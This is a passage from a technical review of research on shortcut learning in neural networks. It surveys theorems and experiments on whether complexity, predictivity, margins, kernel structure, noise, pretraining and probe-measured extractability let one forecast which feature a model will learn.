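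The forecast that a model learns the lowest-degree fit can fail even on a trivial task when the hidden weights are of the usual size and the inputs are ordinary numbers. Suppose the right answer is always 1 and the first input $x_1$ is always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but if every other input takes at least three values and the hidden units compute $(1+z)^2$, the model converges to $\frac{2}{5}x_1 + \frac{3}{5}$.

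Transformers can depart from it too. Pushkin and colleagues trained one to multiply two numbers from {−1, 0, 1}, with at least one of the two always equal to 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. At a moderate learning rate, the transformer settled very close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 + x_1)(1 + x_2) - 2 + (1 - x_1^2)(1 - x_2^2)\right],$$

which has degree 4. On all nine possible pairs, this polynomial equals the smaller of the two numbers. "Take the smaller number" is a perfectly simple rule in words, so the transformer may still have preferred something simple by a measure other than degree. It gives the right product for (0, 0) but is wrong on the other three unseen pairs. The forecaster would have been right to expect a shortcut, but wrong about which one and about what it would do at (0, 0).

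### When some training cases expose the shortcut

In the examples so far, the training cases never distinguish the proxy from the intended rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a task where a few of them do. The label is the XOR (parity) of the first two bits, written here as $-x_1x_2$. The third bit is the proxy, which matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, and the remaining bits are noise. The cases where the third bit matches the label form the majority group, and the exceptions form the minority group.

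Only the XOR rule fits all the data, so the minimum-degree result gives no reason to expect a shortcut here. But that result describes where training ends up, and a network may rely on the third bit for a long time before it gets there. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a two-layer ReLU network as gradient descent trains both layers on a fresh batch of examples at every step. They find three phases:

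1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third bit comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The weights on the third bit then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow in proportion to their size too, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Neither of the first two bits correlates with the label by itself, so a network with small weights gets little gradient towards combining them. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the third bit on almost every input.
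3. For most of training, the network is confidently right on the majority group and about equally confidently wrong on the minority group. The majority cases now have little error left to correct, so the weights on the third bit grow more slowly. The growth of the XOR weights is suppressed exponentially as that confidence increases.

The theorem concerns extreme correlations, where $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of bits $d$ grows. At the end of the third phase, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. By then the network has trained on at least about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third bit were uninformative, so the difficulty of XOR alone doesn't explain the failure. The proof also requires small initial weights, a wide enough network and large batches. The theorem gives no threshold for $\lambda$ at any given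 number of bits, and it covers training only up to a certain time.

Only the third phase needs the extreme correlation. When $\lambda$ is constant, the minority cases can eventually push the weights on the third bit back down. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough $\lambda$, several hidden units picked up the XOR rule around step 500, and the network came to classify both groups correctly. Other units went on responding to the third bit. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this preliminary evidence, since their mathematics for this case covers a single idealized hidden unit. Once its weight on the third bit has levelled off, XOR overtakes it after a time of about

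$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $s_0$ is the strength of the XOR weight at that point and time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $s_0 = 0.01$, this is about 13 if 10 per cent of cases are exceptions and 59 if 1 per cent are. Elliott and colleagues' formula for agents has the same tendency, with a simple policy lasting longer when fewer cases count against it. A forecaster therefore has to know how long training will run as well as how often the shortcut fails.

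### Why a perfectly predictive feature can lose

In the XOR task the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a shortcut can be learned instead of the intended rule even when it is no simpler. The intended feature in its task is an input equal to the label, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut is an input equal to $B$ times the label in 90 per cent of cases and $-B$ times the label in the rest, where $B$ is a constant. All the other inputs are noise. Both features have degree 1 and only the intended one is perfectly predictive, so neither complexity nor predictivity explains why the shortcut would be learned instead.

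A linear model trained on 1,000 cases with 300 inputs and $B = 10$ reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training cases. On test cases where the shortcut was wrong 90 per cent of the time, the model's accuracy stayed below 40 per cent, and it did not rise above chance even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The explanation depends on each case's margin, which is its label times the model's output. The margin is positive when the model is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. The usual loss for classification keeps falling as margins grow, even after every answer is right. When a linear model can classify all the training cases correctly, gradient descent on this loss produces weights whose direction approaches that of the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent therefore favours features that produce a large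 margin from a small weight.

A weight of 1 on the intended feature would give every case a margin of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 to give the same margin on the cases where it is right. It gets the exceptions wrong, but the model can memorize those from their particular noise values. With many noise inputs, the noise weights can be small and barely affect the other cases. Suppose there are ten exceptions among 1,000 cases, with 10,000 noise inputs. By a rough calculation, the squared weights for the shortcut and the memorized exceptions add up to about 0.02, compared with 1 for the intended feature alone. The memorized noise does not help with new exceptions, so the model gets most of them wrong.

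Puli and colleagues prove that the model will probably rely more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if $B$ is large enough, exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, and there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training cases. They also prove that if there are more training cases than inputs, a linear model that gives every training case the same margin uses only the intended feature. In the same experiment, a loss that discouraged very large margins raised test accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. Changing the loss function reversed the outcome on the same data, so a forecast needs to take the loss function into account.

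### Shortcuts as the dominant patterns of a kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one case changes the network's output on another. The kernel breaks down into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the inputs, and training reduces the error along each pattern at a rate set by a number called its eigenvalue. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays fixed during training, so one can compute it beforehand and work out which patterns the network will learn first.

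They analyse a linear network on data that fall into clusters. The shortcut is whatever the largest clusters have in common, and cases that conflict with it form small clusters. Patterns that point towards a large cluster have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. Under squared-error loss they also carry more weight once training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and all at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data has size

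$$\frac{\pi}{V + \pi},$$

where $V$ is the average spread of the data within clusters. With two clusters of 90 and 10 per cent and $V = 0.5$, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. With $V = 0.01$ they are 0.99 and 0.91, so the imbalance has almost disappeared. A count of exceptions is therefore not enough for a forecast, which also needs to take account of how much the cases vary.

Lim and colleagues also prove that penalizing large margins very heavily makes the relative weights approach those under squared error, which still favour the shortcut. The apparent conflict with the remedy that Puli and colleagues proposed comes from a difference between the tasks. In Puli and colleagues' task, a single input equals the label exactly, so a linear model can give every case the same margin. No linear model can do so in Lim and colleagues' task, because the cases in each cluster are spread out.

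To go beyond linear networks, Lim and colleagues measured availability by how closely a set of labels lined up with the kernel's dominant patterns. In a pretrained image network, the shortcut labels scored higher than the correct ones on photographs of birds and of celebrities. But they had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so the comparison explains a known shortcut instead of forecasting one. They also warn that the measure might miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

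### Measuring difficulty without a learner

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, leave the learner out altogether. They define a task's inductive bias complexity as

$$-\log P(\text{low test error} \mid \text{fits the training data}),$$

where the probability is over a rule drawn at random from a very broad set. This is the amount of information that the learner's own preferences have to supply on top of the data. For the three training strings in the parity example, 32 rules fit and one of them is right everywhere, so the complexity is $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits.

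For real tasks, Boopathy and colleagues have to approximate, so they treat the data as lying on spheres, one for each class, and consider all functions that don't vary too rapidly across them. The estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary, and more training data reduces it only slowly. They estimate about $10^{41}$ bits for classifying ImageNet photographs and about $10^{145}$ for learning to tell 20 handwritten characters apart given one example of each. The second figure is larger because the input to that task is a whole set of images. Control tasks score much higher when the system can't observe everything it needs.

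This measure avoids Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments, because it doesn't depend on a real network behaving like a random draw. But it can't predict a shortcut. In the two-bit example where $x_1$ is always 1 in training, four functions fit the training cases, so the complexity is two bits whether the designers want $x_1x_2$ or $x_2$. A learner that prefers low degree would get every unseen input wrong if they want $x_1x_2$ and every one right if they want $x_2$.

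### What each forecast requires

Of the five results, only the minimum-degree result can be used to identify the proxy from the training cases. The XOR and margin theorems assume data constructed to contain the competing feature, and the kernel analysis assumes clusters that already mark the shortcut. Applying any of these three to a new task would require finding a candidate shortcut first.

| Result | Main assumptions | Information used |
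|---|---|---|
| Minimum degree | Two-valued inputs, a rule that uses few of many bits, and full coverage outside the withheld set; proved for wide random-features models and, with linear rules only, for two kinds of linear network | Level 1 to calculate the forecast, level 2 to know whether it applies |
| XOR with a linear shortcut | Two-layer ReLU network, small initial weights, fresh data at each step, a vanishing share of exceptions | Level 2, including the length of training |
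| Margins | Linear model, standard classification loss, few exceptions, many noise inputs, a shortcut on a large scale | Level 2, including the loss function |
| Kernel patterns | Linear network and clustered data, with infinite width for the order of learning and squared error for the final weights | Level 2, or level 3 when measured on a pretrained network |
| Inductive bias complexity | Random draw from a broad set of smooth functions, perfect fit to the training data, idealized shape of the data | Level 1, with no forecast of which rule a network learns |

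## Experiments with features of chosen complexity

The theorems on competing features cover simplified networks. To study ordinary networks, researchers build datasets with an intended feature and a spurious one, and choose the complexity and predictivity of each. They train a network on the data, then test it on cases where the two features predict different labels. The researchers already know the shortcut, so they are testing which feature the network uses and what changes that.

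### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature, its predictivity and its availability. They measure predictivity as the fraction of training cases in which the feature alone gives the right label. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than statistics alone would justify. They varied two properties that they expected to affect availability. Amplification is how large the feature is in the input, and nesting is the number of random nonlinear layers that scramble the feature before the network receives it.

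Each case had two hidden numbers, one for each feature. The sign of the intended feature's number matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of the spurious feature's number matched it no more often. Even the best possible classifier may rely partly on the spurious feature in such data, so Hermann and colleagues measured "shortcut bias", which is how much more the network relied on that feature than the best possible classifier did.

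When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. They also favoured features with less nesting. Deeper networks relied more on a spurious feature that was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as large as the intended one. Networks with linear hidden units had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

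A calculation for very wide two-layer networks gives the same pattern. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu$ its average value in the positive class, where the feature's spread within a class is 1. The approximated ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $a\mu$, while the linear network is equally sensitive to both. Predictivities of 90 and 85 per cent correspond to $\mu \approx 1.28$ and $\mu \approx 1.04$, so the ReLU network should be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The calculation gives only the direction of this preference, which could be very weak because the two features have identical effects up to the eighth derivative of the sensitivity measure. Unlike the linear network here, Puli and colleagues' linear model relied on an amplified shortcut, but they used the standard classification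 loss, whereas Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error.

In images, the counterpart of size is the area a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip over layers, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's. They also used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour each made the network more accurate on birds with mismatched backgrounds. A forecaster can measure area without training anything, so area is a level 1 stand-in for availability.

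### Parities and staircases

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) defined features as functions of bits, which let them set complexity exactly. The intended feature is a function of one group of bits and always gives the right label. The spurious feature is usually a simpler function of a second group, and it matches the label in a fraction $q$ of cases. Any remaining bits are noise.

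They used two families of function. One was parity, with 10 bits in the intended feature and 4 in the spurious one in their main runs. The other was the staircase, where they used 14 and 7. With bits written as +1 and −1, the staircase on $d$ bits is

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d \ge 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With three bits, the terms $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ behave like three independent coin flips, and the label is their majority, so the first bit alone matches the label 75 per cent of the time. A network can start from that bit and add the longer products one by one. Parity has no such starting point, because no smaller group of its bits gives any information about the label. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of bits for a parity but only polynomially for a staircase, even though both functions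 have degree $d$.

Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of fresh data. They recorded how long its answers took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the intended feature on balanced test cases, where the spurious feature did not help predict the label. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, and even one almost as complex as the intended feature slowed learning. How often the spurious feature matched the label made little difference up to about 80 per cent, but beyond that training took much longer. The network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even when the spurious one was right in 99 per cent of cases.

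The shortcut was temporary with unlimited data but often persisted with a fixed dataset. When the network had only 20,000 examples of the parity task, many runs ended with a low correlation with the intended feature, and the result depended heavily on the random initial weights. In a harder staircase task, with 14 bits in the intended feature, 10 in the spurious one, 60,000 examples and $q = 0.9$, the final correlation was 0.56 (about 78 per cent of answers right), compared with 0.76 (about 88 per cent) when the spurious feature was uninformative.

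Qiu and colleagues explain the delay in two steps. At the start of training, the gradient towards the spurious parity is larger than the gradient towards the intended one by a factor of roughly $(2q-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits and $c$ and $s$ are the degrees of the intended and spurious parities. Once the network has learned the spurious parity, it already gets most cases right, so the remaining gradient towards the intended parity shrinks to a fraction

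$$4q(1-q)$$

of what it would have been without the correlation. This is 0.64 when $q$ is 0.8, 0.36 when it is 0.9 and only 0.04 when it is 0.99, which fits the sharp rise in training time. A forecaster who knows $q$ can calculate it before training. The derivation assumes that one part of the network has finished learning the spurious feature while the rest still contributes almost nothing, which was roughly true for the parities.

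In the staircase tasks, however, the network learned both features at the same time. This affects several methods for removing shortcuts, which train a first network briefly, assume that the examples it gets wrong are the ones that contradict the shortcut, and give those examples more weight. These methods identified the right examples in the parity task but not in the harder staircase task.

Learning the intended feature also didn't erase the spurious one. Separate groups of hidden units computed the two features, and when $q$ was high, the spurious group kept its weights long after the network answered correctly. A network that passes a test on distinguishing cases may therefore still contain the shortcut.

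### When every cue is equally predictive

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* makes all the cues equally predictive. Besides the faces, its experiments used images of simple objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three values of each. In training, all four varied together, so each predicted the label perfectly. The test images combined the values freely.

All three architectures tested relied mainly on colour. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer used almost nothing else, while a ResNet made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the experimenters left colour out of the set of predictive cues, the networks relied mainly on scale instead.

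The proposed explanation is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this in general, so the experimenters estimated it by training ResNets of various widths to label the images by one cue at a time. They recorded the size of the smallest network that got fewer than 1 per cent of its training images wrong. Colour took 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 weights missed that threshold for orientation. The order of the cues by network size exactly matches the ResNet's order of preference.

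It is less impressive as a forecast, though, because the estimate comes from training other networks on each cue, which makes it level 4 information, and those networks belong to the same family as the one whose preferences it explains. A second measurement in the same study gave a slightly different order, with shape ahead of scale. The experimenters perturbed the weights of networks that relied on one cue, then retrained them on the ambiguous images to find how large a perturbation made them switch cues.

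In those experiments the cues compete to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output, so that the network had to learn them all. It then measured how much of the variation in the network's internal activity each feature accounted for. One network received 32 bits and was trained to output both the value of a single bit and the parity of four others. It learned both tasks perfectly, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. That share kept growing while the network was learning the parity, long after it had learned the single bit.

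Complexity was only one cause of the gap, which narrowed when the model was trained on the parity first. Features present in 10 per cent of the training cases accounted for less activity than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier generally accounted for more activity. A forecaster who looked only at the complexity of the two rules would miss the effects of training order, feature frequency and output position.

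Changing the architecture could reverse the order. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they too learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When Lampinen and colleagues switched to images of three objects and asked about relations between them, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. None of these networks was using a shortcut, since they got nearly all the answers right. But the results suggest that the feature that dominates a network's activity is not necessarily the one that determines its answers.

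### Noise, and more data that makes things worse

Real training data contain errors that can change which rule fits best. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on strings in which each bit had some chance of being flipped, while the label still came from the original string. They then tested the networks on clean strings.

Suppose the intended rule is "answer 1 if both bits are 1", and each bit is flipped with probability 0.3. When the network receives 11, the original string was 11 with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, so the best guess is 0 even for this input. The most accurate rule on the noisy data is therefore to always answer 0, which is wrong for 11 on clean data. One can predict this shortcut from the specification alone, by calculating the best rule for noisy inputs from the intended rule and the flip rate.

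For some functions, such as parity and a majority vote among an odd number of bits, this calculation gives back the intended rule. Peters and colleagues found that transformers learned these functions from noisy inputs much better than LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. On majority votes with modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Parity was harder, and many runs of both kinds failed, but the transformers succeeded more often.

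On random functions of a few bits, the transformers usually failed to learn the intended rule, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. Across the 3,200 functions sampled, the best rule for the noisy data was usually less sensitive than the intended rule and never more sensitive. An earlier study, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), found that transformers lean towards low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs do. But any good learner would favour a low-sensitivity rule that is also more accurate in training, so the results on random functions can't establish that simplicity caused the failures.

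Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which a much less sensitive rule was almost exactly as accurate on the noisy data. Transformers moved towards this shortcut, while LSTMs trained on the same task missed the intended rule because they memorized the training cases. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the intended rule, but only if the term's strength was within a narrow range. The shift towards the shortcut also required quite high noise rates, which natural datasets may not have.

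*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) built on this work by comparing transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each feature was the parity of a hidden half of $d$ bits. A larger $d$ made the feature less available, and adding noise lowered its predictivity. Noise hurt the MLPs more, because they tended to memorize the noisy cases, while a larger $d$ hurt the transformers more. These differences grew with more data.

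More data could also make the transformers worse. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both architectures reliably learned a noiseless feature with $d = 16$. With ten times as many examples and the same number of steps, the MLP managed $d = 22$, but the transformer did worse than before. When every batch was new, it failed on features larger than $d = 10$. The transformer's accuracy at $d = 18$ shows what went wrong:

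| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training accuracy | 10,000 steps: test accuracy | Steps scaled to data: training accuracy | Steps scaled to data: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the training set. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it learned nothing. The last two columns come from runs in which the number of steps grew with the dataset, so that the transformer saw each example about 320 times. In those runs it learned the feature perfectly from 80,000 examples, so the extra data slowed training but did not lower the accuracy the transformer could eventually reach. Paren suggests that more varied data make the gradient noisier, but does not test this.

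These runs had only one feature, so the failures were not shortcuts. Paren also gave the networks five weak features, each right 60 per cent of the time, and a strong feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. With a constant supply of new examples, the MLP improved, but the transformer often got worse. When the weak features had only two bits each, both architectures could use strong features of up to 12 bits. Qiu and colleagues' parity results would suggest the opposite, since simpler spurious features did more harm there. But the two setups differ in many ways, and larger weak features add more varying bits to the input, which may make the strong feature harder to find.

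The comparison of architectures is rough because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs and were trained with a different learning rate and different regularization (measures that discourage memorization).

### Measures of simplicity that disagree

The claim that networks prefer simple features yields a forecast only if someone can say which feature is simpler, and researchers measure simplicity in many ways. Besides degree, sensitivity and Kolmogorov complexity, Paren lists the number of linear pieces needed for the boundary between the classes, the frequency of the pattern (how rapidly it varies across the input), the size of the smallest model that can learn the feature, and how easily a linear readout can recover it before training.

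On constructed data it is easy to make these measures disagree. Here are the degree, the average sensitivity and the number of linear pieces for five rules on strings of 20 bits:

| Rule | Degree | Average sensitivity | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 | one |
| Majority of 5 bits | 5 | 1.9 | one |
| Staircase on 5 bits | 5 | 3 | several |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | 4 | several |
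| Parity of 5 bits | 5 | 5 | several |

The parity of four bits is simpler than the majority of five by degree, but more complex by the other two measures. Peters and colleagues trained networks on both rules and found the parity much harder to learn, so degree gives the wrong order here. Degree also can't distinguish the last rule from the staircase, although parities take far longer to learn as the number of bits grows.

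Paren argues that the disagreement may not matter much outside specially constructed functions. All the measures reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, so they are probably highly correlated on ordinary data. If so, a forecaster could use whichever is easiest to calculate. But none of these studies tested this by comparing several of the measures on natural data, and some of the measures are hard to apply to such data. Degree and sensitivity, for example, are defined exactly for strings of bits, but no single pixel in a photograph is equivalent to a bit.

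Even an agreed measure of complexity would only rank the features, and a forecaster would still not know how much predictivity a network will give up for simplicity. In another of Paren's experiments, one feature had 8 bits and was right 85 per cent of the time, while the other had between 6 and 12 bits and was right between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. The transformers did slightly better when they had to use the 8-bit feature because the other was noisy, and the MLPs did slightly better when the other feature was large but reliable. With 80,000 or more examples, and correspondingly more training steps for the transformer, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination. With that much data, it would have been wrong to forecast that the network would use a simpler but less predictive feature, so a forecaster needs to know the amount of data as well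 as the complexity of the two features.

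## Measuring the model before it learns the task

A forecaster who has ranked two features by complexity still doesn't know which one a particular network will learn more easily. The forecaster can measure the network before it trains on the task, and these measurements are level 3 information. This requires the model and examples labelled for each feature, so the forecaster must already have a candidate shortcut in mind.

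### Probes and description length

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some feature of a network's input from the network's internal activity. The network's own weights normally stay fixed. If a probe can predict the colour of a pictured object from an image network's activity, colour is decodable from that activity. Most probes are linear, meaning they can only take weighted sums of the activity, so they do little computation of their own.

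Accuracy can miss differences in how easily features are learned, because two features can both reach 99 per cent even though one takes far more examples. *Minimum description length* (MDL) measures this difference in bits. Suppose two people have the same 1,000 sentences, and one has to send the other a yes-or-no label for each. With no way to predict the labels, each takes one bit. If both people train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, the next label takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to that label. At 99 per cent, that is about 0.015 bits. If the classifier guesses for the first 100 labels and then gives each correct label a probability of 99 per cent, the total is about 113 bits. If it needs 800 labels to reach that point, the total is about 803. A shorter description means higher *extractability*, researchers' term for availability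 measured on a model before it trains on the task.

### Easy features in an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear probes to two untrained convolutional networks. The test images varied in shape, colour and texture, with ten options for each. In both networks colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

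They then trained the networks on pictures in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. Afterwards, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture, just as in the untrained networks. In one network, some layers carried less information about shape after training on the colour and shape pair than before, although shape perfectly predicted the label.

This is a small test of the forecast, since it covers only two pairings of three features, and a random ranking of the three would have matched both results one time in six. It also measured what the networks represented rather than which feature determined their answers, and Lampinen's later work with Chan and Hermann suggests that these can differ.

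Hermann and Lampinen tested the probe's forecast in an experiment on 32-bit inputs. A single linear layer could extract one feature, while the other required an XOR and matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. The easy feature was also easier to decode before training. But anyone who knew that only one of the features required an XOR would have made the same forecast, so the probe added little here.

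### How much contrary evidence a model needs

Pretrained language models pose a harder problem, because their preferences for certain features come partly from text unrelated to the task. After BERT, a language model from 2018, was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words were the same. In 90 per cent of the training cases with such overlap, the first sentence did imply the second. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activity with over 90 per cent accuracy, so the better feature was available to the model.

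Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities determine which feature a model uses. One is the share of distinguishing cases in the training data, which in their experiments were always cases with the spurious feature but not the intended one. The other is the relative extractability of the two features,

$$\frac{\text{MDL(spurious)}}{\text{MDL(intended)}},$$

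which is above 1 when the intended feature is the easier one.

The first experiment used a small recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once distinguishing cases made up 0.1 per cent of the data. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its description was about a thousand times longer than the spurious feature's, and the network kept making errors even when distinguishing cases made up a large part of the data.

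In their main test, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of English sentences that a model had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, the intended feature might be subject-verb agreement and the spurious one an opening word such as "often". For each dataset, they tried shares of distinguishing cases from 0 to 50 per cent and found the smallest that gave nearly perfect performance. The rank correlation between that share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.50 for GPT-2 and −0.58 for a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors. Where the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, the models learned it even without any distinguishing cases. The measurement can therefore identify tasks on which no shortcut will appear.

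Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model to measure description length, instead of fitting a small probe to fixed activity. Their measurement is a short training run on each feature by itself, which is close to level 4. For the English sentences, they also needed distinguishing cases to take the measurement. They note that the correlations don't establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

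Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with rewards in place of correct answers. GPT-2 received the opening of a film review with a short marker in front and had to continue it, while another model scored the sentiment of the text. If the intended feature was present, positive text earned the reward, and otherwise negative text did. When training contained no distinguishing cases, the average reward on distinguishing prompts rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues report statistically significant correlations, but they show them as plots and give no coefficients. They also report how many distinguishing cases it took to earn a high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature:

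| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | "Review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. The hardest feature for GPT-2 to extract was whether the number of spaces is even. This is a parity, so a forecaster would also have flagged it as hard from the specification.

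The 50 per cent in the bottom row may not represent success. At high shares of distinguishing cases, the reward in that task dropped sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Prompts with only the intended feature never appeared in training, and on these, more distinguishing cases clearly helped only in the ratings task. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only training runs that went reasonably well.

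### Pretraining changes the preference

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept the tasks fixed and varied the pretraining. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. Each of their 20 tasks paired a linguistic feature with a surface one. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the others had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features.

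Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn each feature when only that feature fitted the training labels. Nearly all of them could, except that models pretrained on less than 100 million words failed to learn two grammatical features. When both features fitted the labels, only the published model often relied on the linguistic one, and it still relied on the surface feature much of the time.

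Adding a few distinguishing cases revealed differences among the other models. The billion-word models switched to the linguistic rule when these cases made up between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the training data. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and the million-word models had not fully switched even at 1 per cent. A model can therefore need far more pretraining data to favour a feature than to represent it well. A probe that only checks whether the feature is decodable would miss this gap. Measuring relative extractability might reveal it, but Warstadt and colleagues did not do so.

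The models' preferences also varied by surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length, even when training included no distinguishing cases, but strongly preferred to rely on title case. A forecast that models prefer surface features in general would have been wrong about length.

The models differed in size as well as in the amount of text, and the published RoBERTa was trained on more kinds of text. Choices made before pretraining may matter too. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scale of the random starting weights in different layers affects whether a network can reuse its pretrained features and keep refining them. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers allow both, which improves generalization on tasks that rely on some of the pretrained features.

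### Rating features against one another

Experiments in 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, tested whether one number per feature is enough for forecasting, which would avoid the slow work of measuring every pair of features. In one experiment, the experimenters fine-tuned the model to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English code. The model classified these by language. They ran the same kind of test on 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, which ranged from capital letters to lying.

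They then gave each feature a strength, chosen so that the difference between two strengths matched how decisively the model followed one feature over the other, much as chess ratings do for players. To test whether the strengths predicted new pairings, they left out one pair, refitted the strengths and forecast the result for that pair. They forecast the winner correctly for 92.4 per cent of pairs, and for 96.5 per cent when they applied the same method to linear probes trained on the same passages.

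These are good forecasts, but they are at level 4 because each feature's strength came from its other contests in the same model. The experimenters also measured, at level 3, how far a feature shifted the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. The shift had a rank correlation with strength in fine-tuning of 0.63 when it was averaged over the passage, and 0.85 when it was measured at the position where the model was about to answer.

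A single number per feature also misses some effects. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, the model learned mood. When the experimenters instead paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, the model gave nearly every passage the same label after around 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature it learned. The experimenters also found that the number of counterexamples in the training data mattered, rather than their share, which Lovering and colleagues varied. AI tools did most of the work, and the experimenters think there is around an 80 per cent chance that the overall picture is right.

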